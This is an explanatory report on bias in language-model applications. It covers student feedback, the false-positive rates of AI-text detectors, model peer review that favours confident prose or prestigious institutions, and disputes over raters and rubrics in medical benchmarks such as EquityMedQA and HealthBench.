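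### When personalised feedback helps

Human teachers show similar patterns. *Marked Pedagogies* cites research in which teachers, especially White teachers, gave minority students too much praise and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Other studies it cites found that teachers expected less of English learners and students with learning disabilities. Models may have learned these patterns from human-written text. Replacing a model's comments with a teacher's would not necessarily remove the bias. The fairest comparison would give teachers and models the same labelled essays.

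Extra help with grammar can still suit an English learner, but it shouldn't replace comments on the argument. Suppose a teacher allows five comments per essay, and an English learner's essay has several tense errors and an unsupported main claim. One comment could explain the tense rule with two examples from the essay, leaving four for the claim and its evidence. If all five comments correct verbs, the student may fix the grammar but leave the main claim unsupported.

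Encouragement also has limits. A student who has stopped trying might respond well to a friendly opening, but *Marked Pedagogies* notes that feedback can discourage students when it implies that they can't improve. Praise for a weak paragraph gives the student no reason to rewrite it.

Teachers can reduce the risk by describing the student's work instead of the student's group. With a note such as "Her last two essays made claims without evidence", the model has a specific problem to look for, whereas "she is Hispanic" mostly leaves it to guess what feedback she needs. However, teachers may not control what the model receives, because a feedback tool connected to a school's records could add a disability or language label automatically. Most platforms don't disclose how they prompt their models, so a teacher might never find out.

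### Detectors of AI-written text

Many schools also use software that estimates whether a student's essay came from a language model. A false positive here is a human-written text that the software labels as AI-written. Plagiarism software can show the copied source, but these detectors give the student nothing to check or dispute.

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), which tested seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students as AI-written, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The researchers attributed this to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the next word. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary. When the researchers used ChatGPT to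 make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

Newer tests give mixed results. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three types of detector. Learners' grammar mistakes made their Czech less predictable, which outweighed the effect of their smaller vocabulary. They also ran one commercial detector, Plagramme, on the original English essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, a large improvement on 2023 but still a serious gap. Its results were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so something else must explain the remaining errors.

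*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found much lower false positive rates with two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. It tested them on essays that applicants to a US master's programme had submitted before ChatGPT became available, so the essays were almost certainly written by humans. GPTZero's strictest setting flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays, depending on the year, and Pangram's flagged at most 0.1%. International applicants and those who had taken an English test were no more likely to be wrongly flagged. But GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants, too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also probably write better English than many school pupils who are still learning it.

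False-positive rates depend heavily on the detector and setting. When Isley and colleagues also counted texts labelled "mixed", meaning partly AI-written, Pangram's rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags everything probably has a badly chosen cut-off, but a school that downloads it could still accuse every student. Professional human editing raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others, even though the authors and content stayed the same.

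Students who use AI only to polish or translate their own work also risk being flagged by AI detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are correct if the rules ban all AI help, but many teachers allow grammar correction. More than 96% of AI-rewritten abstracts escaped both detectors after software had disguised them. A detector may therefore flag an English learner who had a few sentences corrected while missing a student who set out to cheat.

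Evidence on other groups is more limited. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector from 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is small, the forum someone posts in is an imperfect indicator of whether they are autistic, and the detector is long out of date.

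### How many innocent students get flagged

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many students, because schools check so many essays. Suppose 1,000 students write ten essays each, 9,000 of the 10,000 essays are honest, and the detector catches 80% of the 1,000 written by AI. It then flags 800 AI-written essays, plus some honest ones:

| False-positive rate | Honest essays flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong | Chance that a student with ten honest essays gets at least one flag |
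|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 135 | 14% | 14% |
| 23.1% | 2,079 | 72% | 93% |

The first rate is typical of GPTZero's strictest setting in the admissions data. The second is close to GPTZero's rate when "mixed" labels and less confident results also count as flags. The third is Plagramme's rate on the TOEFL essays. If fewer students cheat, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 149 wrong flags and 80 correct ones.

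The last column is calculated as if a detector's mistakes fell on students at random. This seems roughly true at low rates, since applicants in the admissions data submitted about five essays each, and an applicant was about five times as likely as a single essay to be falsely flagged. At 23.1%, the detector would probably flag the same students repeatedly because of how they write. Fewer than 93% of students would then get a flag, but those who did could face repeated accusations, and a teacher might wrongly treat the second flag as confirmation of the first.

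Without detectors, teachers would rely on their own suspicions, which can also be unfair. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of US teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and the rate was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero had classed it as human about a third of the time. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality and GPTZero's classification. An honest applicant whose writing resembles a chatbot's could therefore lose marks without being accused of anything.

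## Peer review and help for researchers

Researchers use language models to find earlier work, write papers, review other people's papers and explain results to the public. The models may work less well for authors who write in a second language, work at little-known institutions or study subjects that reviewers consider minor. Human reviewers already treat some of these authors worse, so it is more useful to compare models with human reviewers than with a perfectly fair reviewer.

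ICLR, a large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews and hides authors' names from reviewers during review. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed 76,453 of these reviews from 2018 to 2024. For each paper, they calculated the share of authors working in countries whose applicants usually need an English test to enter a US university. Papers with a higher share got lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it, even after the researchers allowed for the reviewers' other comments. But country is a crude guide to someone's first language, and some of the papers may really have been less clear.

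### Native or non-native, confident or hesitant

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rewrote papers in different styles to separate the effect of style from the quality of the science. Their October 2026 experiment used 504 papers from ICLR's 2026 cycle, half of which the conference had accepted. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each. The "native" version had a more varied and advanced vocabulary than the "non-native" one, but both were grammatical. The confident and hesitant versions made the same claims with different degrees of certainty. For example, a problem that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version "appears challenging" in the hesitant one.

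Six models reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers set the threshold for acceptance at 4.5.

| Reviewer | Native / non-native version rated higher | Confident / hesitant version rated higher | Only confident / only hesitant version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
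| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

No difference in ratings between native and non-native versions was statistically significant. All six models preferred the confident versions, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini to 7 times for Claude. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly every paper well above the threshold, so style almost never changed their decisions.

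The hesitant versions hedged unusually heavily, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models rated the hesitant versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above them. Most of the effect therefore seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging, and an author with an ordinary style would probably gain little by sounding bolder. The hesitant versions may also have changed the papers' claims slightly, since they scored lowest on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895, compared with at least 0.963 for the others).

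To check that the test could detect a language preference, the researchers repeated it on 126 papers after telling three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and presentation. The instructions did not mention native speakers. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, Claude 4.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. The rewrites therefore differed enough for the test to detect a strong preference.

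The test could still have missed a weak preference. GPT-5.5 accepted only the native version of 6.2% of papers and only the non-native version of 3.0%, or about 31 papers against 15. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time, which isn't surprising when six models are tested. But GPT-5.5 also significantly preferred the native version in a follow-up where both versions were worded confidently, so it may have a small bias.

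The experiment also says little about authors whose English contains errors, because the rewrites had none. Macharla Vasu and colleagues note that second-language authors express certainty differently from native speakers, so a penalty for hedging could fall more heavily on some of them. (Changes of tone also made models' medical advice less accurate.)

No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so nobody knows whether human reviewers would penalise hedging as much. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when it is in non-native-like English. On the original ICLR papers, Claude agreed with human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835). A model can therefore match human ratings well and still have a strong bias towards confident writing.

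Human reviewers also change what they reward. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, compared human ratings of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025 with ratings that one family of models produced in early 2025. At first, people gave higher ratings to papers whose abstracts had more long, non-technical words. An abstract one standard deviation more complex went with a rating 0.142 standard deviations higher. This link disappeared as chatbots made such prose easy to produce, with the coefficient falling to −0.015. For the models, it stayed at about 0.08. The effect is small, but it suggests that a model can keep giving higher ratings to elaborate English after people have stopped.

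### Famous and little-known universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested whether an author's university affects reviews by GPT-4o-mini. They took ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading journal, and replaced each article's authors with one invented author. This author was from Harvard or Stanford, or from a less prestigious public university in the same state (Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus, respectively). The 40 invented names suggested different genders and races. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the model produced 402,500 responses as either an editor or a specialist reviewer.

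Naming a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant increase (p = 0.045), and the editor's rejection rate hardly changed. The drop in editor scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gender and race had very small effects on average, but the gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points worse for women at the less prestigious universities than at the famous ones.

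The paper's title overstates these results. Howell and colleagues compared identical papers, so they couldn't test whether prestige outweighs merit. The 1% penalty is also small, taking less than one point off a score of 80 out of 100. But *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, and a small penalty would probably change more decisions about borderline work. The audit covers only one older model and four universities. Howell and colleagues cite another audit, of nine models, that also found a bias towards highly ranked institutions, so GPT-4o-mini isn't the only model that favours them.

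Human reviewers favour prestige too. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, which Howell and colleagues cite, hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. Howell and colleagues' own audit had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the model is more biased than people. Removing names may not hide authors from a model. GPT-4o-mini initially identified who had really written six of the ten papers, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this.

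In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, especially those from low-income countries, while two small models favoured the Global North. When the models received a single request, they approved it wherever the person came from, so these preferences may matter only when something is scarce.

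### Papers about languages other than English

Reviewers can also penalise a paper for its subject. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, looked for this in 15,645 reviews from language technology conferences. They counted a comment as negative bias if it devalued a paper because of the language it studied, without regard to what the authors claimed. Asking for tests in Japanese is reasonable if the authors say their method works in every language, but not if they say it is for Korean. Empty praise for choosing a neglected language counted as positive bias.

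| Language studied | Reviews | Reviews with any bias | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.4% | 43 | 2 |
| One other language | 676 | 14.8% | 71 | 31 |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 4.2% | 51 | 31 |

Among 73 negative comments that experts labelled by hand, 62% demanded that the work apply to other languages, 16% dismissed its impact, 12% questioned the choice of language, and 9% treated English as the standard.

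The 40-fold gap between English and other languages is less certain than it looks, because Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the biased comments and a false-alarm rate of only 0.4% would account for all the English ones. But false alarms would have to be very common to explain the 14.8% for other languages, and the model did well on 529 comments that people had labelled. Barkhordar and colleagues counted comments, so their figures don't show how many papers were rejected because of the language they studied. They also didn't test language models as reviewers, which could learn the same bias from published reviews.

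### Does writing help lead to acceptance?

Language models can make writing in English much cheaper for people who would otherwise need an editor or translator. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used software to identify abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. For authors who had such an abstract, they compared output before and after the first one with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using models.

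After they started using a language model, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with white-sounding names in English-speaking countries. These figures could overstate the benefit, because authors may start using a model when they have more results to write up. Still, the larger gain for Asian authors is what one would expect if models make it easier to write in a second language.

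There is less evidence that assistance gets papers accepted. After ChatGPT's release, the gaps that Lepp and Smith had found in ratings and comments on clarity narrowed slightly, but for most groups the change was not statistically significant. The exception was authors in China, whom reviewers no longer seemed to rate more harshly than others. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, complex writing went with a higher chance of publication for papers written without a model, but a lower chance for papers written with one. None of these studies randomly assigned authors to use a model, so they can't show how much assistance changes a paper's chances.

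Lepp and Smith's interviews with 14 conference participants suggest one reason the gaps persisted. Some reviewers had treated grammatical errors as a sign that the author was foreign and the science was weak. When those errors became rarer, they began to treat ChatGPT's style the same way. An author with weak English can therefore be marked down whether or not they use ChatGPT for help.

Writing assistance from language models may also create new inequalities. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that papers with signs of model assistance more often had first authors in non-English-speaking settings, but warns that researchers don't have equal access to advanced tools. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) argues that models steer second-language authors towards American English, which could make other kinds of English even less acceptable in journals.

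### Finding papers and experts, and explaining results

Models tend to choose famous papers when they fill in references on their own. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), the papers they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those human authors chose. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, Bing users opened more books and newer, less-cited papers than Google users did. Both results can be right, because a search engine can find papers that a model would not suggest unaided, and people choose which results to open. Bias by nationality may be weaker than bias towards fame. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no significant difference in gender, race or country between the authors that three models recommended and the real distribution.

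The quality of a search can also depend on which subscriptions a university pays for. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared AI tools with a manual review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The tools found most of the important articles but missed older work more often, and they reached some publishers' articles far more easily than others'. The study recommends searching with subscription access, which researchers at poorer institutions may not have.

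Researchers also use models to find supervisors and collaborators. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models to name professors for a student or recruiter in one of five countries. The stated country affected the answers much more than the language of the prompt did. Among the suggested scholars who were real, the share who worked in the stated country was about 18 percentage points higher for Japan and 30 points lower for Ecuador than for Germany. The prompt didn't ask for local professors, so a foreign name isn't necessarily a mistake, but a student who can't leave Ecuador would get fewer useful suggestions.

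More capable models named real, relevant scholars more reliably, but their lists were not much more representative of the profession. In a test on physicists, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) found in *Whose Name Comes Up?* that web search made Gemini models' recommendations more accurate but less balanced by gender.

A model's summary of research for the public can mislead some readers even if every statement in it is true. "The drug halved the risk" is easy to read, but someone who doesn't know that the risk fell from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 may overestimate the benefit. Including both figures helps only readers who can compare them. Readability formulas based on word and sentence length would miss both problems. A better test would be to have readers with different schooling and first languages read the summary and say how many people in 1,000 the drug would help.

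## Who decides what a good answer is

The size of a performance gap depends on the standard used to score the answers, and someone has to choose that standard. It may be an answer key, a rubric, human raters' opinions or another language model's output. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), which tested a chatbot in Nepali, shows how much the choice can matter. Raters found 62.1% of the answers accurate, but only 35.1% also met the study's other requirements, such as being relevant, safe, in the right language and not too long. Two groups could therefore get equally accurate answers, yet one group could get fewer answers that meet all the requirements.

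### How an average hides a minority

Suppose 100 raters score an explanation of a diagnosis from 1 to 5. Eighty of them give it 5, and the other 20, who can't follow its medical vocabulary, give it 1:

average = (80 × 5 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.2

In one example, 100 raters score two explanations. The first averages above 4 but is useless to 20 of them, while the second, which is plainer, gets a 4 from everyone. A developer who goes by the average will choose the first. It would also win a vote by 80 to 20, and preference training uses choices like these. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) notes that training on pooled preferences may build a single consensus set of values into a model.

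The outcome also depends on whom the developer recruits. If people who can't follow the vocabulary make up a share s of the raters, the first explanation's average is 5 − 4s, which is above 4.0 only when s is below 25%. With 30 such raters instead of 20, the plainer explanation would win. Reporting the two groups' averages separately, as 5 and 1, would reveal the problem whatever the mix. (Some training methods go further and protect the worst-served group.)

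A minority's low scores aren't always a reason to change an answer. If 20 raters dislike an answer because it correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, the developer should keep it. Developers therefore need to know why raters disagree as well as who they are.

### EquityMedQA and its three groups of raters

In 2024, researchers at Google made the first large attempt to build fairness between groups into the evaluation of medical answers. Earlier tests of this kind had been smaller and had used physicians as raters. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, describe EquityMedQA, a collection of seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers:

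| Set | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Open questions, many with a biased premise |
| EHAI | 300 | Questions about health inequalities, mainly in the US |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Questions people wrote after studying a model's failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 | Questions a model wrote from the same kind of failures |
| TRINDS | 106 | Questions about tropical and infectious diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Human-written pairs that differ in identity or context |
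| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Model-written pairs of the same kind |

Physicians, specialists in health equity and members of the public ("consumers") rated answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model at the time. The rubric covered six kinds of bias: inaccuracy for some groups, leaving out their experiences, stereotyping, ignoring social causes of ill health, accepting a biased premise, and withholding information or resources. Raters judged single answers, compared two answers to one question, or compared the answers to a pair of questions. The study collected 17,099 ratings.

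Physicians, equity experts and consumers all rated answers to 140 ordinary medical questions and 100 from OMAQ. The equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of their ratings and the physicians in 7.8%. When each group decided by majority vote, the consumers reported bias more often than either group of experts.

Across EquityMedQA as a whole, physicians reported bias slightly more often than equity experts (14.1% versus 12.6%), but which group found more problems depended on the questions. Equity experts found more inaccuracy and more missing perspectives in answers about US health inequalities, while physicians found more bias in answers to ordinary health searches and to questions written by a model. For the paired questions, equity experts were more likely to say that the two people should ideally get different answers. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look for biological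 explanations, equity experts for social ones, and consumers for what matches their own experience, but the study didn't test this.

Among the consumers in the study, younger raters reported more bias than older ones, and Black raters reported more than White raters. The difference between genders was not significant. A panel of older White raters would therefore probably have reported less bias in the same model.

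The results also depend on how many raters must flag an answer before it counts as biased. If three raters each independently have a 20% chance of flagging an answer, there is a 49% chance that at least one flags it, but only a 10% chance that at least two do. In the study, counting an answer as biased after a single vote widened the differences between the groups of raters, and requiring a majority narrowed them. Requiring a majority filters out careless ratings, but it also discards problems that only one rater has the knowledge or experience to notice.

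This happened when the team reused the nine questions that Omiye and colleagues had used to test models for debunked racial claims. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and White patients have different skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended kidney formulas with a race adjustment. Recruiting varied raters didn't solve this problem, because whether skin thickness differs is a factual question, and raters needed to know the answer or look it up.

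Most of the questions had no answer key, so the study can't show which group of raters was right when they disagreed. Raters who were asked only about bias may also have flagged answers that were poor but not biased.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses detailed rubrics instead of general questions about bias. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria and a median of 11 per conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, but a language model generated most of the conversations from situations they had listed.

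Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion:

score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Suppose a user reports sudden weakness in one arm. An answer earns 10 points for advising an ambulance, 5 for asking when the weakness began and 5 for plain language, and loses 8 for suggesting that the user wait until tomorrow. A plainly written answer that advises an ambulance but doesn't ask about timing scores 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. One that asks about timing in plain language but suggests waiting scores (5 + 5 − 8) ÷ 20, or 10%. Without that suggestion, it would score 50% even though it doesn't mention an ambulance, because points for lesser qualities can make up for a serious omission.

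More than a fifth of the conversations (1,098) concern global health. The physicians came from 60 countries, which is wide coverage, but that total doesn't show how many came from each, and most of the questions are in English.

The physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of their judgements, usually two for each case, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The physicians approved 77% of answers overall. Two people approving answers at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

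Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, but equally strict physicians can still have different priorities. For example, an Indian and an American physician could each approve 77% of answers but approve different ones. The physicians are anonymous in the data, so the analysis can't show whether those from different countries disagreed about particular topics.

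Missing or ambiguous information in a case multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, but genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. More complete test cases could therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Answers that suit Mumbai but lose points

*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot from a Mumbai charity that serves women in an underserved community. The researchers selected 330 single-message questions about sexual and reproductive health, and the chatbot answered 244. Its scores were consistently low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly. Two of the researchers then read the answers and identified seven examples where they thought the rubric was at fault.

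In one example, a user asked about the laws on breastfeeding in public. Myna Bolo said that no Indian law forbids it and suggested using a shawl for privacy. The answer lost points because the rubric required it to mention US law and differences between countries. Another answer, about the cost of a contraceptive coil, gave Indian prices and noted that government hospitals fit it free, but the rubric required US insurance rules and a price in dollars.

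These are good examples, but the questions didn't say where the user lived. A chatbot with users all over the world should mention that breastfeeding laws vary, while one that serves only people in Mumbai doesn't need to. Requiring either chatbot to mention US law in particular is hard to defend.

Some of the other examples are weaker. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and couldn't sleep, and asked for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, and lost points for not naming any antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reply that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs without a consultation. But it could tell her that effective medicines exist and that a doctor can prescribe them, which seems more useful than suggesting tea.

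Dey and colleagues don't report how many of the low scores came from unsuitable criteria and how many from bad answers, so the study shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure its size. They recommend keeping HealthBench and adding checks, labelled by region and date, that give credit for locally valid answers.

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how well HealthBench fitted Japanese medicine. It classed 82.1% of the conversations as directly usable, but only 39.1% of the rubrics. The rubric figure may make the fit look worse than it is. The counts add up to 5,000, one per conversation, so the model seems to have classified each conversation's whole set of criteria rather than the 48,562 individual ones. If 8% of criteria needed changing and were spread at random, about 60% of rubrics with 11 criteria would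 contain at least one of them. Japanese doctors would need to check the criteria one by one to find out how many need changing.

Other critics object to relying on physicians' opinions at all. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that this can turn regional habits and personal quirks into a standard, and that HealthBench has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases. They would tie each criterion to a published clinical guideline. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion is worth more than another. Guidelines would make the reasons easier to check, but they differ between countries, so someone would still have to choose which country's to use.

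*InclusionMed* (2026), a November audit of 388 medical benchmarks, left HealthBench out of a new index because it no longer separated current models well enough. The index uses a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases where clinicians ask the questions. None of the five benchmarks in the index is mainly about helping patients. Researchers could identify the country for 338 of the index's 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the US.

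### When the local answer is the doubtful one

A benchmark can also go wrong by favouring local practice. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five freely available medical models on more than 100 herbal remedies from ten African countries. Each multiple-choice question offered two herbal remedies and two Western drugs, and the correct answer was always a herbal remedy. The questions with full context asked which traditional plant was most appropriate, so a model that chose a Western drug had not answered the question.

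The models mostly followed that instruction but often chose the wrong plant. BioMistral-7B chose the right one 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 48.7%. Even the most accurate model, UltraMedicalLLM-70B, chose the wrong plant in 37.8% of cases. This gap in knowledge could be dangerous if a patient followed the advice.

Nimo and colleagues also conclude that models default to Western medicine, based on a separate test in which three small models completed a sentence with either a herbal remedy or a Western drug. When given no examples or special instructions, the models favoured the drug in roughly 73% to 80% of cases. Whether this is bias depends on whether the two treatments work equally well. The researchers say they kept only remedies with published evidence of comparable results, but acknowledge that the two may not be equivalent in every case. For example, their list includes bitter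 leaf for fever and malaria, and it isn't bias to prefer a proven malaria drug.

Local knowledge also matters in less controversial ways. *AfriMed-QA* (2024), a set of African medical exam questions, gives as examples the look of a skin lesion on darker skin and the drugs and tests a clinic has available.

### Pluralistic alignment

Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things from medicine, rather than because one side has its facts wrong. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) points out that doctors with different values can make different decisions that are equally defensible. Pluralistic alignment is the idea that a model should reflect this variety instead of a single average view.

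*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect differing views. An "Overton" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a "steerable" model follows a perspective it is given, and a "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose a woman of 84 with incurable cancer asks whether to have more chemotherapy, which might give her two extra months but make her feel ill for most of them. Another user asks whether antibiotics cure colds. The three approaches would work as follows:

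| Approach | More chemotherapy? | Do antibiotics cure colds? |
|---|---|---|
| Present the range of views | Explains why some people choose treatment and others comfort care | Says no, because no other answer is reasonable |
| Follow a stated view | Leans towards comfort care if she says that feeling well at home matters most | Wrongly says yes to a user who believes it |
| Match the spread of opinion | Recommends comfort care on 60% of runs if 60% of similar patients choose it | Wrongly says yes on 30% of runs if 30% of people believe it |

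The first two approaches help with the cancer question, and they work well together if the model explains the options and then asks the woman what matters to her. Matching the spread of opinion is a poor way to advise anyone, because the recommendation would depend on chance. It is better suited to predicting how a population would answer a survey. Only the first approach gives the right answer to the question about colds, and only if whoever sets the range of reasonable views leaves out the false one.

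Many health questions combine facts and values. How long chemotherapy is likely to extend the woman's life is a factual question, and the estimate shouldn't change with her beliefs. But she should decide whether the extra time is worth the side effects.

*VITAL* (2025) tests all three approaches on health questions. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes the dataset as containing 13,601 situations that involve a conflict of values and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. Software measures what share of the relevant values an answer covers, whether it follows the perspective in the prompt, and how much the model's choices differ from people's. Prompting a model worked better than a more complex method that combined several models. However, an answer that covers more values isn't necessarily better advice, and a long list of viewpoints might not help a frightened patient decide.

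### Tests written by people who use chatbots

Researchers can involve users in creating a benchmark from the start, rather than correcting it after physicians have written it. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) did this in India for a project called Samiksha, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. They interviewed five health charities and community groups about what people ask and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One worker asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, and another asked how to control diabetes without taking tablets.

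Twenty-three native speakers rated answers from three models for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy. The team wrote no answer key because, they argued, many of the questions have no single right answer and a key would bring back the institutional biases they wanted to avoid.

Asking community members to rate answers works well for clarity and practicality, because they know whether they could follow the advice. It works less well for accuracy, because someone without medical training can't reliably tell whether a fluent claim about dengue is true. Clinicians could check the facts while community members judge the rest.

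The 15 question writers were also less varied than the word "community" suggests. All were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 had studied beyond high school. Older people and those who have never used a chatbot might ask different questions.

### Models as judges

Human ratings take time and money, so many researchers use a language model to score the answers instead. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Agreement was between 55% and 75% in both cases.

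Agreement between models and people was much worse in Samiksha. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, scored answers that human raters also scored. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relationship. The models gave nearly everything high marks, and their scores didn't reflect differences that people noticed. Both the models and the people rated Llama-3.1-405B the weakest of the three models being evaluated, but in direct comparisons people preferred Qwen3 while GPT-4o favored Sarvam-M.

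The weak correlation may come partly from noise in the human scores. If only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected real differences between answers, even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only 0.5. Knowing how closely the human raters agreed with one another would help to show how much of the problem lies with the models.

HealthBench's grader decides whether an answer meets a specific criterion that a physician wrote, while Samiksha's judges had to decide for themselves whether an answer was helpful. Models are probably more reliable at the first task, but even a reliable grader will apply a bad criterion. Myna Bolo, for example, lost points for leaving out US breastfeeding law because the grader was following its instructions.

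Model judges are less dependable in some languages than in others. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares five model judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria, and combining several models raised this to 5. GPT-5 was too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. The judges did substantially worse when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English. Such errors can distort the measured gap between languages, as they can with HealMed's judge, which was too harsh on Japanese answers. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found in *Who Judges the Judge?*, a study of French medical questions, that the model that wrote an answer can also affect how it is judged.

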